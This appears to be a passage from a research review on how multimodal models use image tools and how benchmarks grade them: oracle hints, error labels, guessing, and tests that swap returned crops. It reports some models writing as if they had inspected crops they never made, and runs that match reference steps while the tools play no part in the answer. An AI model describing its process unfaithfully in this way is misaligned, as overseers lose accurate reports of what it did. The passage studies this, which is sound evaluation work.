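| Gemini 3 Pro on Agentic-MME | 56.3% | 49.5% |

So neither interface is better in general, though functions look safer for weaker models. VTC-Bench also barely tests the advantages of code, because its instructions forbid any operation outside the tool list.

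### Giving away part of the solution

An oracle hint gives a model part of the reference solution during the test. If the model then succeeds, the hint presumably removed the difficulty that stopped it. Wei and colleagues used two levels of hint on Agentic-MME. At the lower level, they gave the model the correct intermediate images, such as the right crop. At the higher level, they added a written description of each step and masked words that would reveal the answer.

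| Model | Hint | All tasks | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 52.2% | 67.6% | 43.8% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Images | 58.4% | 76.6% | 45.5% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Images and steps | 76.2% | 89.6% | 71.9% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | None | 42.9% | 58.8% | 34.3% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Images | 49.4% | 72.1% | 38.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Images and steps | 72.8% | 88.6% | 66.7% | 46.9% |

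A model that is given the right crop can't fail by cropping the wrong part of the image. Giving Gemini 3 Flash the images raised its score by 6.1 points, which suggests that missing or badly aimed image operations cause only a small part of its failures. Adding the step descriptions raised the score by another 17.8 points. The descriptions specify what to look for and in what order, so poor planning seems to account for those lost points. The images repaired 13% of the model's original failures and the descriptions another 37%, while half remained.

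However, the split between 6 and 18 points depends on the order in which the team added the hints. A correct crop may be much more useful to a model that knows why it needs the crop. If the descriptions alone had brought Gemini 3 Flash to 62%, a gain of 10 points, then adding the images would have gained another 14, and execution would look like the larger problem. The team didn't test descriptions alone, so the experiment can't rule this out.

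The descriptions may also help a model understand the question as well as plan the work. For example, one task asks for the number of Blues players in part of an ice rink, multiplied by the total number of players on the ice. Its reference includes a search for the team's jersey colour and a rule for whom to leave out of the count.

With both hints together, Qwen3-VL-235B's overall score rose by 30 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 24, although Wei and colleagues write that the stronger model, Gemini, benefits more from the hints. Qwen's gain may be even larger, since its score without hints is 42.9% in this experiment but 34.9% in the paper's main results. Both hints together shrink the gap between the two models from 9.4 points to 3.4, so much of Qwen's disadvantage seems to lie in working out what to do.

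The checkpoint scores are consistent with this. On Level 3 with function calls, Qwen3-VL-235B produced the right images more often than Gemini 3 Pro, passing 48.4% of the visual evidence checkpoints compared with Gemini's 28.8%. But Qwen passed only 8.1% of the search checkpoints, compared with 18.2% for Gemini, and answered only 10.1% of the tasks correctly, compared with 33.3%. The choice of judge probably doesn't explain such differences, since Gemini 3 Pro's overall score for visual evidence stayed between 63.3% and 65.6% across three judge models and human experts.

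Zhu and colleagues tried a different hint on VTC-Bench. They pasted the whole reference chain into the prompt and told the model it could refer to the chain. Gemini 3 Flash and a mid-sized Qwen model improved modestly, while DeepEyes hardly improved. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models struggle to work out the logic of a multi-step solution even when they know the right tools.

On VTC-Bench, the small gain from including the tool sequence in the prompt suggests that models fail more at choosing arguments and reading results than at planning. A model that has the sequence and still fails must be failing at something the sequence leaves open, unless it ignored the sequence or the sequence was bad. In the coin example, the hint would tell the model to call Denoise, In-Range Color and Morphology, in that order. The model would still have to find bounds that catch every red coin, choose a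 brush that doesn't merge neighbours, and read the final count correctly.

The two experiments also differ in how much work remains once the model has a plan. A model that knows it should look up when a company was founded only has to type a short query, but one that knows it needs a colour mask still has to do most of the work. A plan should therefore help more on Agentic-MME, where many tasks involve search, than on VTC-Bench. The Agentic-MME hints also included finished images, so the model could skip most of the image processing.

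### What the error labels count

Another way to locate failures is to read the failed runs and label each with its cause. Wei and colleagues did this by hand for five models, using seven labels. The table below merges two pairs of labels. "Did not act" covers runs that skipped a necessary image operation or search. "Wrong target" covers image operations that missed the evidence and searches with a poor query. "Did not stop" means the model kept cropping or searching after it could already have had what it needed.

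| Model | Did not act | Wrong target | Did not stop | Faulty call or code | Misread the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 32.5% | 27.9% | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.6% | 29.4% | 25.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 27.1% | 32.8% | 24.9% | 14.3% | 0.9% |
| DeepEyesV2 | 48.7% | 25.3% | 16.1% | 9.5% | 0.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro's failures split about evenly among failing to act, aiming at the wrong thing and failing to stop. Whether to act and when to stop are planning decisions, so planning seems to cause more failures than execution in all five models. Faulty tool calls are rare except in Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepEyesV2. Wei and colleagues report that these come mostly from code and that using function calls nearly eliminates them.

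Misreading hardly appears, which is surprising because other studies found that perception was the main problem. Scale AI reported in October 2025 that perception errors made up 70% to 82% of all failures on VisualToolBench. On AgentVista, Su and colleagues found that the most common error in all four models they analysed was misidentifying something in the picture, ahead of false claims about facts.

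Much of the disagreement comes from how failures are labeled. Suppose a model looks at the full photograph of the coins, mistakes a red one for brown and answers six without calling a tool. This is a missing image operation under Wei and colleagues' scheme, but would be a perception error under a scheme without that label. Both labels are accurate, since the model got the color wrong and also skipped an operation that would have helped it see. Wei and colleagues count a run as misread only if the model first produced a good image. Their solvability check, which was meant to remove tasks with illegible evidence, makes misread runs rarer still.

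Their scheme also gives each run only one label, for the earliest or most consequential problem. This hides later problems, and the hint experiment suggests that there are many. Gemini 3 Flash still failed half of the tasks it had originally failed, even with both the correct images and the step descriptions. Those hints should have fixed most missing and badly aimed image operations, yet almost no runs are labeled as misreading or poor searches. Many runs probably had a second fault that caused the failure once the hints removed the first. Some may have gone wrong in ways that no label covers, such as faulty arithmetic or a misunderstood question.

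Reading a run closely does not always show whether planning or execution caused the failure. In an example on the *AgentVista* project page, Gemini 3 Pro is given a photograph of 35 loose jigsaw pieces and has to assemble them to find where the missing piece belongs. It planned to separate the pieces from the white background and match their edges, but its code found only 24 regions because some neighbouring pieces had merged. The model noticed this and tried morphological operations with a small brush, but still got 24. It then displayed those regions and never reached an answer.

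The page labels this run a tool execution failure, and a larger brush might have separated the pieces. But before trying Morphology, the model had noted that the pieces lay in rows of six, with five in the last, and had planned to go through them row by row instead of detecting outlines, yet its code kept detecting outlines. This could be called poor execution, because the model had a sensible second plan, or poor planning, because it chose steps that didn't fit that plan.

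### Small models and large ones

Whether models fail at planning or at execution may also depend on their ability. In MM-ToolSandBox, Ma, Feng and colleagues found that small models mostly fail at deciding what to do, while larger ones increasingly fail at reading the images. They attributed 53% of failures to wrong information taken from an image in an otherwise correct workflow. For instance, an assistant might open the right app and create the right calendar entry, but with a date it misread from a poster.

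Their second score, which measures how closely the final state of the apps matches the expected one on a scale from 0 to 1, supports this. Claude 4.5 Opus averaged 0.85. If its successful runs all scored 1, its failed runs averaged about 0.70, so most of the entries were right even when the model failed. The same calculation gives 0.59 for the failed runs of a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, which failed far more often.

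Claude 4.5 Opus did well on tasks in which each lookup provides the input for the next, so dependence between steps doesn't seem to be the main obstacle here. Tasks that required combining or filtering information from several pictures were nearly twice as hard. Success was also almost 20 points lower when all the pictures arrived at the start than when they arrived one by one. Ma, Feng and colleagues attribute this gap to the model having to return to a picture after dozens of tool calls, and they see memory for several images as a key weakness. A long chain of image operations could cause the same problem, since each call adds another picture to keep track of.

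Nearly all models did better on AgentVista tasks with several images than on those with one, so more images don't in themselves hurt performance. Gemini 3 Pro scored 36.8% with several images and 23.7% with one. AgentVista's extra images often show the same thing from another angle, so a detail that is unclear in one may be clear in another. In MM-ToolSandBox, however, each image can hold a different fact that the model needs.

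Poor visual perception can't explain all the failures of large models either. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 29.1% of the MM-ToolSandBox scenarios without thinking mode, 36.1% with thinking set to medium, and 41.5% with it set to high. Longer thinking doesn't make the input images clearer, although it may lead the model to inspect them again or catch a misreading.

### Failures that come and go

A model may also be able to solve a task but succeed on only some attempts. Su and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash attempt each AgentVista task up to 16 times.

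| Attempts per task | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer | 21.1% | 34.2% | 51.7% |
| Correct answer after the model picks its best attempt | 21.1% | 26.3% | 30.6% |

On about 30% of the tasks, the model failed on its first attempt but got the answer right in at least one of the other 15. Its failures on these tasks don't come from a fixed inability to see the detail or find a plan. But some of the successes may be lucky guesses, because 16 attempts give it many chances to guess a short answer.

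The rest of the tasks look different. A randomly chosen attempt was correct about 18% of the time. If every task had the same 18% chance of success, 16 independent attempts would produce at least one correct answer on

$$1 - 0.82^{16} \approx 96\%$$

of the tasks. The actual figure is 52%, so the chances must vary widely, and nearly half the tasks stayed out of reach in all 16 attempts. On the others, the model often couldn't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. When it chose among the 16 itself, it picked a correct answer on only 30.6% of the tasks, about three fifths of those where it had one.

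## How often is a right answer reached without the evidence from the tools?

Final-answer grading gives full credit for lucky guesses and for answers the model reached without help from its tool calls. Arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much guessing adds to a score, but it is harder to establish whether the tool calls contributed. Since late 2025, researchers have tried to find out by checking what the returned images show, and by replacing them with useless ones to see whether the answers change.

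### What guessing adds

The VTC-Bench paper doesn't give the number of options for its 538 multiple-choice questions. If the open questions are counted as wrong, random guessing would score about 20% on the whole benchmark with four options per question, 26.4% with three, and 15.8% with five.

The published scores suggest that three options is too few. V-Thinker, a small open model trained to use image tools, had the lowest score without tools, at 22.1%. In the seven tasks that Zhu and colleagues list as multiple-choice, it answered 141 of 585 questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 149 correctly. With three options, random guessing would get about 180 right, so both models would have done much worse than chance. With four options, random guessing would get about 135 right, and V-Thinker's result would be hard to distinguish from chance.

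With four options, the same correction for guessing as in the comparison of difficulty tiers gives an estimate for the best model. Those seven tasks contain 538 multiple-choice and 47 open questions, and Gemini 3 Pro with code answered 283 of them correctly. If $k$ is again the share of answers that the model knows, then

$$538\left(k + \frac{1-k}{4}\right) + 47k = 283, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad k \approx 0.33.$$

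The number of lucky guesses is then $538\,(1-k)/4 \approx 90$, or about a quarter of the model's 348 right answers on the whole benchmark. For V-Thinker without tools, the same calculation gives about 133 lucky guesses among 150 right answers. But models rarely guess blindly. A model that can rule out two of the four options has an even chance of guessing right, and it is unclear whether a right answer then counts as knowledge or luck.

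Over four attempts, random picks among four options produce at least one right answer 68% of the time.

Such corrections apply to a whole score. They can't show which answers were lucky, or whether the others came from the tools or from the original picture.

### Is the object in the crop?

In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two small open models trained to crop pictures, on the large photographs of V\*Bench. They called tool use faithful if a returned image contained the evidence that the question asked about. To check this, they gave GPT-4o the question and one crop at a time, and asked whether the crop clearly showed anything the question mentioned. A run passed if at least one crop did.

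Among the correct answers, 57% of DeepEyes's and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's came with a crop of the right object. The test is lenient, because a crop of one object is enough even when the question asks how two objects lie relative to each other. On the larger 8K pictures of HR-Bench, the shares were only about 10% for DeepEyes and 11% for Pixel-Reasoner, based on the published figures, yet both models still answered almost 70% of the questions correctly.

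Hou and colleagues suggest that the models often guess from clues in the text, such as the answer options. Guessing can explain only a small part of the V\*Bench result, where random picks score 36% and DeepEyes scored 84.8%. If DeepEyes knew some answers and guessed the rest, about a tenth of its right answers would be lucky guesses, but 43% of its right answers came without a faithful crop. Most of the others in that 43% probably came from the original photograph, which the model can see throughout.

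A model can have a low share of faithful runs even if it crops accurately, because the scoring procedure also counts a right answer as unfaithful when the model never made a crop. Thyme had a faithful crop for only about 8% of its right answers on V\*Bench, but Hou and colleagues found that it called a tool in fewer than 10% of its runs. Answering directly is reasonable when the object is visible, but Thyme often wrote as if it were looking at a cropped image when it hadn't made one.

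A crop can also show the right object and have no effect on the answer. To test for this, the team disrupted every image that the tools returned on V\*Bench by masking it, replacing it with noise or a random part of the photograph, or leaving it out. DeepEyes changed its answer on about 5% of the questions under each disruption, and Pixel-Reasoner on 1% to 4%. Even the team's own model, trained with an extra reward for useful crops, changed its answer on only 8% to 10%, although about 80% of its right answers came with a crop of the right object.

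The crops did affect what this last model did. Depending on the disruption, it changed its later tool calls on a quarter to a half of the questions. It then often reasoned in text alone or answered directly, and reached the same answer. When a model can get an answer from either the crop or the photograph, removing the crop leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model had relied on the crop when it was there.

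### Switching the tools off

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) is a more thorough audit. It distinguishes three ways a model can get from a picture and a question to an answer. The model can answer from the original picture, it can learn something from a returned crop, or the act of calling the tool can itself shift the answer, whatever the crop shows. For example, a model that writes that it will zoom in on the rubber glove may become more confident in the answer "rubber" just because it wrote the word.

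The audit covers six open models, with at most about 8 billion parameters each, and only one operation, cropping a region and enlarging it. It has three tests. The first compares each model's accuracy with and without tools, the second replaces every crop in a run with a random one, and the third replaces a single crop. The table shows accuracy on V\*Bench in the first two tests.

| Model | No tools | Tools | Random crops | Random crops, answer forced | Runs that hit the call limit with random crops |
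|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | – | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | – | 0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | – | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% | 84.8% |

Without tools, every model answers at least 80% of the questions correctly. Tools add nothing to DeepEyes's score and 3 to 7 points to the others'. They help more where the picture alone is less informative. On VisualProbe, a harder test with open-ended answers, Mini-o3 scored 33.7% without tools and 55.0% with them.

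This comparison can't show where a gain comes from. When the team switched the tools off, they also replaced each model's usual instructions with a short request to reason step by step, so part of the difference may come from the wording. Thyme averaged 0.1 tool calls per question on V\*Bench, and most of its three-point gain remained when the crops were random, so most of the gain did not come from the content of the crops.

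### Replacing every crop

In the second test, the model chooses a region as usual but receives a crop of the same shape from a random place in the photograph. The run then continues, so the model can respond to the substituted crop. The swap had almost no effect on DeepEyes. For a question about a glove's material, the team returned pure noise instead of a crop. DeepEyes wrote that the glove had a smooth, pliable texture and answered "rubber", as it had predicted before the call.

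Thyme's accuracy also barely changed, but it made so few calls that random crops could have little effect, so its result is almost no evidence of how it uses the crops it does make. Pixel-Reasoner's dependence on its crops varied with the benchmark. With random crops, it lost only 2 points on V\*Bench but 15 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a larger set of questions about detailed everyday scenes, where it fell from 64.4% to 49.3%. It had scored 54.4% there without tools, so it did worse with random crops than with no tools.

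Mini-o3's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 23.6%. It often detected that the crop didn't show what it had requested and tried again, and its average rose from 2.1 calls per question to 9.1. The limit was 12 calls, and a run that reached it without an answer counted as wrong. To separate this effect from the loss of evidence, the team repeated the test and required an answer at the limit. Mini-o3 then scored 36.6%, so running out of calls accounts for about 13 points of its 64-point drop. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it accounts for 43 points of the 61-point drop.

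Wang and colleagues take the remaining drop as a sign that the models had lost useful evidence, though they add that other reactions may play a part. Those reactions must account for most of the drop. Without any crops, Mini-o3 still answers 82.3% of the questions correctly. With random crops and a forced answer, it does no better than random guessing. The model has the photograph in both cases, so the random crops must be interfering with its reading of the photograph, either because it relies on them too much or because a dozen irrelevant pictures distract it. The test shows that Mini-o3 responds strongly to what its tools return, but not that good crops add 64 points to its accuracy. The comparison without tools puts their net benefit on V\*Bench at about 5 points.

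Accuracy also depends on how plausible the replacement looks. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% when the tool returned plain black images, twice its score with random crops. In one run it output an apology for a technical problem with the image and went back to the original photograph. A crop of the wrong corner is less obviously a fault than a black image, because it could be the region the model requested.

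### Replacing one crop

Once a random crop has changed the next tool call, the rest of the run is no longer comparable with the original. In the third test, the team therefore change only the returned image and keep everything before it fixed, including the model's text and the tool call. They then measure how strongly the model favours the correct option.

To do this, they append the marker that opens the model's answer and read off the probabilities of the answer letters. The probability gap is

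$$g = P(\text{correct option}) - P(\text{strongest wrong option}),$$

which runs from $-1$ to $1$. Let $g_{i-1}$ be the gap before call $i$, $g_i^{\text{real}}$ the gap after the real crop and $g_i^{\text{rand}}$ the gap after a random crop of the same shape. The Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) of the call is the increase with the real crop minus the increase with the random one:

$$\text{VEG}_i = (g_i^{\text{real}} - g_{i-1}) - (g_i^{\text{rand}} - g_{i-1}) = g_i^{\text{real}} - g_i^{\text{rand}}.$$

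Suppose the question is about the glove and the correct answer is "rubber". These probabilities are invented:

| Moment | "Rubber" | Strongest wrong option | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| After the call, with the real crop | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| After the call, with a random crop | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The real crop raises the gap by 0.63. A random crop raises it by 0.20 even though it shows no glove, so this part of the increase can't come from what the crop shows. The VEG is $0.63 - 0.20 = 0.43$. In the actual test, the team averages over three random crops for each call.

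They report these averages for three models on V\*Bench. "Near zero" means a VEG between −0.01 and 0.01.

| Model | Increase with the real crop | Increase with a random crop | VEG | Calls with a VEG near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% |

DeepEyes's confidence in the correct answer rises a lot after a tool call, but 87% of the increase also occurs with a random crop. Wang and colleagues attribute this shared increase to the call itself. The measurement may also contribute, because the reading before the call makes the model answer when it would normally call a tool, and its probabilities may be unusually flat at that point. This measurement effect wouldn't change the VEG, since $g_{i-1}$ cancels out.

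Qwen3-VL-8B's average VEG combines two very different groups of calls. In 64% of calls, the gap was already above 0.95 before the crop arrived, and VEG was about zero. In the others, VEG averaged 0.55, so the crops had a large effect when the model was still uncertain. But in runs that ended with a wrong answer, the average VEG was −0.20, meaning the real crops favoured the correct option less than random ones did.

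Mini-o3's crops became less useful as a run went on. The average VEG was 0.104 for the first call, 0.070 for the second, 0.032 for the third and 0.011 for later ones. A grader that counted each extra crop as further investigation would reward calls that, on average, contributed almost nothing.

### Where the gain in accuracy comes from

Wang and colleagues use these measurements to sort runs into four groups, applying the rules in this order:

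- *No call*: the model doesn't use a tool.
- *Calling Without Looking*: the gap is above 0.95 before the first call, or no crop in the run has a VEG of at least 0.01.
- *Looking Without Planning*: at least one crop helps, but the model goes on calling after the gap has passed 0.95, or it reaches the call limit.
- *Calibrated*: all other runs.

They then split each model's gain from tools on V\*Bench among the groups. Each cell gives a group's share of the runs and then its contribution to the gain in percentage points.

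| Model | No call | Calling Without Looking | Looking Without Planning | Calibrated | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% / 0.0 | 72.8% / −0.5 | 0.0% / 0.0 | 7.9% / +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% / −0.2 | 58.6% / +2.0 | 4.2% / −0.9 | 24.1% / +3.5 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% / −0.5 | 70.7% / −0.2 | 3.1% / −0.1 | 20.9% / +7.6 | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% / −0.3 | 34.6% / +1.9 | 9.9% / +0.6 | 45.0% / +3.3 | +5.5 |

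Calibrated runs are a minority for every model but account for most of any gain. The pattern is similar on HR-Bench's 4K images, where Calibrated runs were 10% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs and accounted for 4.4 points of its 5.0-point gain.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. The gap measures confidence in the *correct* option. A run with a gap above 0.95 before the first call was already about to be right, so tools can't improve it, and the rules exclude it from the Calibrated group. In the Calibrated runs, a crop moved the model towards the correct option, so those runs should be right more often. The sizes of the groups are more informative. For DeepEyes and both Qwen models, the crops came too late to matter or didn't help in at least 59% of runs.

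The name "Calling Without Looking" is also misleading for some of these runs. If every crop in a run moves the model towards a wrong option, no VEG reaches 0.01 and the run is put in this group, even though the model looked and was worse off. The name fits better when the model had already decided. The text before the call already stated the eventual answer in about 58% of the runs in this group, compared with about 28% of the Calibrated runs.

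DeepEyes made no tool call in 19.4% of runs, which may also change how to read the 57% from Hou and colleagues. If the same share of its right answers in their data involved no crop, then about 70% of the right answers that did involve one had the object in view. This adjustment is rough, because another table in the audit gives DeepEyes an average of one call per question, which doesn't fit with so many runs having none.

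Wang and colleagues suspect that training on right answers alone causes these habits, but they did not test this. It is also not known how far the results apply to larger models. Replacing all the crops would work with any model whose tool results researchers can intercept, but the VEG also requires the probabilities of the answer letters. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini don't let researchers intercept tool results or see those probabilities.

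### When someone else does the drawing

*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a way to test closed models. The tested model writes an instruction, such as to mark an object or draw a line between two points, and a separate image program carries it out and returns the altered picture. The researchers control that program, so they can have it return a wrong picture.

Their benchmark has 1,200 problems, 100 in each of 12 categories that range from geometry to photographs of robots at work. To remove problems that a model can solve from words alone, the team had one model describe each picture in detail and another try to answer from the description. They dropped a problem if at least three of five attempts succeeded. All but 127 of the remaining problems have free-form answers, so guessing adds much less to scores than it does on VTC-Bench.

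Each model worked through all the problems under four conditions.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in text about the original picture | 50.2% | 57.0% |
| Proposes drawings, but gets none back | 48.0% | 58.2% |
| Gets its drawings back | 44.6% | 56.2% |
| Gets corrupted drawings back | 42.3% | 53.9% |

Neither model gained from seeing its drawings. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best when it only planned them, though differences of one or two points on 1,200 problems could be chance. GPT-5.5 scored 5.6 points lower with drawing than with text reasoning, which is too large a drop to be chance. Geometry, where it fell from 81% to 46%, and spatial puzzles, where it fell from 69% to 41%, account for 63 of the 67 right answers it lost. Bad drawings can't fully explain the drop, because its geometry score had already fallen to 60% when it only proposed them. The required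 format, one small step at a time, seems to hinder GPT-5.5 on problems it can otherwise solve. It did better in both categories with corrupted drawings (55% and 45%) than with ordinary ones.

Corrupted drawings lowered scores more on other tasks. On scenes of simple three-dimensional objects, Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped from 77.5% to 64.5%. In one of these problems, altered markers changed o3's count from two objects to five. Yan and colleagues point out that a model can therefore depend on the returned picture even when correct pictures don't improve its score. Similarly, Mini-o3 lost far more from bad crops than it gained from good ones.

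Across all 1,200 problems, corruption changed 52% of GPT-5.5's answers and 33% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, although each model's accuracy fell by only about 2 points. Many of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or offset each other. Some answers would change between two ordinary runs anyway, so the 52% and 33% overstate the effect of the corruption. The fall in accuracy probably understates it, because the image program didn't always corrupt the picture properly. When people checked 120 of the corrupted runs, only 68 met all five of the team's criteria at least partly. On those 68, accuracy fell by 8.8 points, but that is a difference of only six answers.

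The team also had GPT-5.4 score the most important drawing step in every run on three qualities, giving each a 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows the averages.

| Quality | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The requested operation is relevant | 0.985 | 0.976 |
| The drawing matches the request | 0.616 | 0.630 |
| Later reasoning uses the drawing | 0.772 | 0.694 |

The models almost always asked for something sensible, but the drawings they got back were often imprecise or wrong. Much of this may be due to the image program rather than the tested models. An OpenCV crop, by contrast, returns exactly the rectangle requested, so a bad crop comes from bad coordinates. The judge's scores are approximate. Two people who reviewed 240 of the runs found 70% of the scores for the drawings reasonable and another 23% partly reasonable.

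Better drawings helped mainly by turning fewer right answers wrong. In the three-dimensional scenes, across the four tested models, drawings that scored 0 changed 6.4% of answers from wrong to right and 15.7% from right to wrong, compared with runs in which the models only proposed the drawings. For drawings that scored 1, meaning the operation was relevant and correctly drawn, the figures were 8.5% and 8.2%, which is almost no net improvement.

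### A matching trajectory that plays no part

These results are also a problem for trajectory grading. The See2Think runs would score very well on choice of operation. Even checking that the returned image contains the evidence doesn't show that the model used it, because the answer can be the same without the image.

Suppose a model looks at the photograph of the coins, writes that it sees seven red ones, and then makes all five reference calls with suitable arguments. Connected Components returns seven regions, and the model answers seven. It gets full marks on exact match, recall, precision, the visual checkpoint and final-answer grading. It also gets full marks on efficiency, because tracing the answer back leads to the count of seven and the four calls behind it. But the model had its answer before the first call. On the next tray, where one coin lies in shadow, it may see only six and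 dismiss the seventh region that the tool finds.

A judge model that reads the whole run can look for signs that the reasoning uses the returned image, but such signs aren't reliable either. In the three-dimensional scenes, the judge's scores did predict how much accuracy would fall when the drawings were corrupted. It fell by 15.5 points where the judge had found clear use of the drawing and by 3.5 where it had found none. For diagrams and real-world pictures, corrupting the drawings changed accuracy by only about one point or less, even where the judge had found clear use.

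Changing the observation tests this more directly. In the coin example, a researcher could return a mask with five discs and see what the model answers. An answer of five would show that the model relies on the mask, but also that it doesn't check the mask against the photograph, which Zhu and colleagues count as a failure in its own right. An answer of seven could mean that the model never looked at the mask, or that it noticed the conflict, recounted the coins in the photograph and rightly rejected the mask. To tell which happened, the researcher would have to read what the model wrote after the mask came back, or see whether it repeated a call.

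## When does grading the steps misjudge a good run?

Grading the steps can reward a run that matches its reference at every step even though the tools play no part in the answer. It can also penalize a model that works out the answer properly, because the model's steps differ from the reference or because the grader misreads them. Run B of the coin task is an invented example, which counts the coins correctly in two calls but fails exact match. VTC-Bench may contain many real examples of this error.

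### Two calls where the reference has five

Gemini 3 Flash answered 50.7% of VTC-Bench's questions correctly with only 1.89 calls per question, of which 1.20 led to its answer. The benchmark's reference solutions average 5.04 calls. Zhu and colleagues call these references "optimal, ground-truth tool-calling patterns" and fault models for failing to match them. If the references are optimal, Flash stops too early. But Flash may already have enough information to answer when it stops, and the references may include unnecessary steps.

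The published averages put a limit on how long its successful chains can have been. Flash gave 345 right answers and made about 816 effective calls in all 680 runs. Even if every one of those calls had belonged to a run with a right answer, such runs would average only

$$\frac{816}{345} \approx 2.4$$

effective calls, less than half the length of the average reference. Flash may have succeeded mainly on questions with short references, which would explain part of the gap. Its runs also hardly ever exceeded the reference in length. The mean length error is 3.26 and the difference between the two averages is 3.15, so calls beyond the reference's length come to about 0.06 per question. (The figures for effective calls don't fit together as well. The paper gives a length error of 3.64, which can't be smaller than the difference between the averages, 3.84, unless the two cover different runs.)

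This doesn't yet show that the references are too long, because Flash also answered 46.5% of the questions correctly without tools. That is 316 right answers, only 29 fewer than with tools, so most of its successes are weak evidence of how long a useful chain has to be. A grader that took off marks for missing steps in these runs would penalize the model for skipping work it didn't need, but the steps might still be necessary on harder questions. The real disagreement is about the questions Flash gets wrong without tools.

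The evidence on those is mixed. Flash's runs with more than two steps did better than its average, which suggests that longer chains help, although the model chose when to make them. But its score rose only modestly when Zhu and colleagues put the reference toolchain into the prompt. If stopping too early were its main fault, a list of the missing steps should have helped a lot, unless the model executed those steps badly.

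### Deleting steps and adding them

Two experiments on the questions that Flash fails without tools would do much to settle this. In one, the researchers would run the reference chain, give the observations to a model and record how often it answers correctly. They would then delete one call at a time, passing the previous call's output straight to the next call, and drop every step whose removal leaves accuracy unchanged. In the other, they would continue Flash's short failed runs with the remaining reference calls.

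If deletion shortens most chains to about two calls and the added calls fix few failures, the references are too long. If nearly every deletion lowers accuracy and the added calls fix many failures, the references are about the right length and Flash does stop too early. The results may well vary by question and by model. Even when no call can be deleted from a chain without lowering accuracy, a shorter chain that uses quite different tools may also work.

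*DetourBench* (2026), a text benchmark, did something similar. It tests agents that search through linked records, such as safety rules or freight documents, before they commit to a decision. Its shortest solutions pass through 314 records and actions in total. Deleting them one at a time made the goal unreachable in 309 cases, and the other five had substitutes. In the coin task, the same audit would remove Rotate.

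### Writing down more than one route

The most direct remedy is to store several reference solutions. *MAMath-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics problems given as text, pictures or sound. It breaks each solution into milestones, each stating the conditions, the rule applied and the intermediate conclusion. Where annotators noticed that a problem had distinct solutions, they wrote a milestone sequence for each.

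They did so for 63 of the 800 problems with correct solutions, or 8%. Many of the other 737 may have a second solution that nobody noticed. Annotation takes considerable work. A hard problem has between 6 and 20 milestones, eight graduate students reviewed the annotations in pairs, and two professors settled the disputes. For the coin task, an annotator could write one chain that isolates red by colour range, another that traces outlines and a third that crops each coin. But no annotator could list every crop that shows a coin clearly, so the grader would still need to allow some variation in each chain's tool arguments.

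*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the alternatives inside the checkpoints. Its agents use text services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A checkpoint can require a call to any one of several interchangeable tools, or require a certain value to appear in some tool's output. The order is partial, so one step must precede another only if the second depends on the first. In the coin task, Denoise would have to come before In-Range Color. Rotate could come anywhere, and the agent could skip it if the annotator left it out of the checkpoints.

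Of the 4,651 checkpoints that require a tool call, 84.5% accept only one tool, and the rest accept between two and twelve. Kamiński and colleagues checked by hand that the listed alternatives are equivalent, but they didn't measure how many equivalents the lists omit. They also replay recorded tool outputs so that every model works in the same environment. A call that resembles no recorded one returns an error, so a route that depends on such a call fails even if it would have worked on the live service.

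The human check suggests that this costs many good runs. Annotators reviewed 750 results from one model, Qwen3.6-35B, and agreed with the grader 74% of the time. When the grader reported a pass, they agreed about 95% of the time. The model passed 48.5% of the tasks, so if the reviewed results had the same share of passes, wrong passes would account for only 2.4 of the 26 points of disagreement. The remaining 23.6 points would all be fails that people thought should have been passes, and that is

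$$\frac{23.6}{100 - 48.5} \approx 46\%$$

of all fails. By the annotators' standard, the model would have solved about 70% of the tasks. Kamiński and colleagues do call their scores lower bounds. Their abstract, though, supports the grader's reliability with an agreement of 0.76, and that figure measures how far the annotators agreed with one another about the grader's verdicts, not how far they agreed with the grader.

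Partial orders and sets of interchangeable tools would suit image tasks well. Replaying recorded tool outputs would not, because a crop a few pixels wider than the recorded one has no recorded output. Image benchmarks don't need replay, since an OpenCV operation gives the same result whenever it runs on the same picture with the same arguments.

### Routes from plans and from past runs

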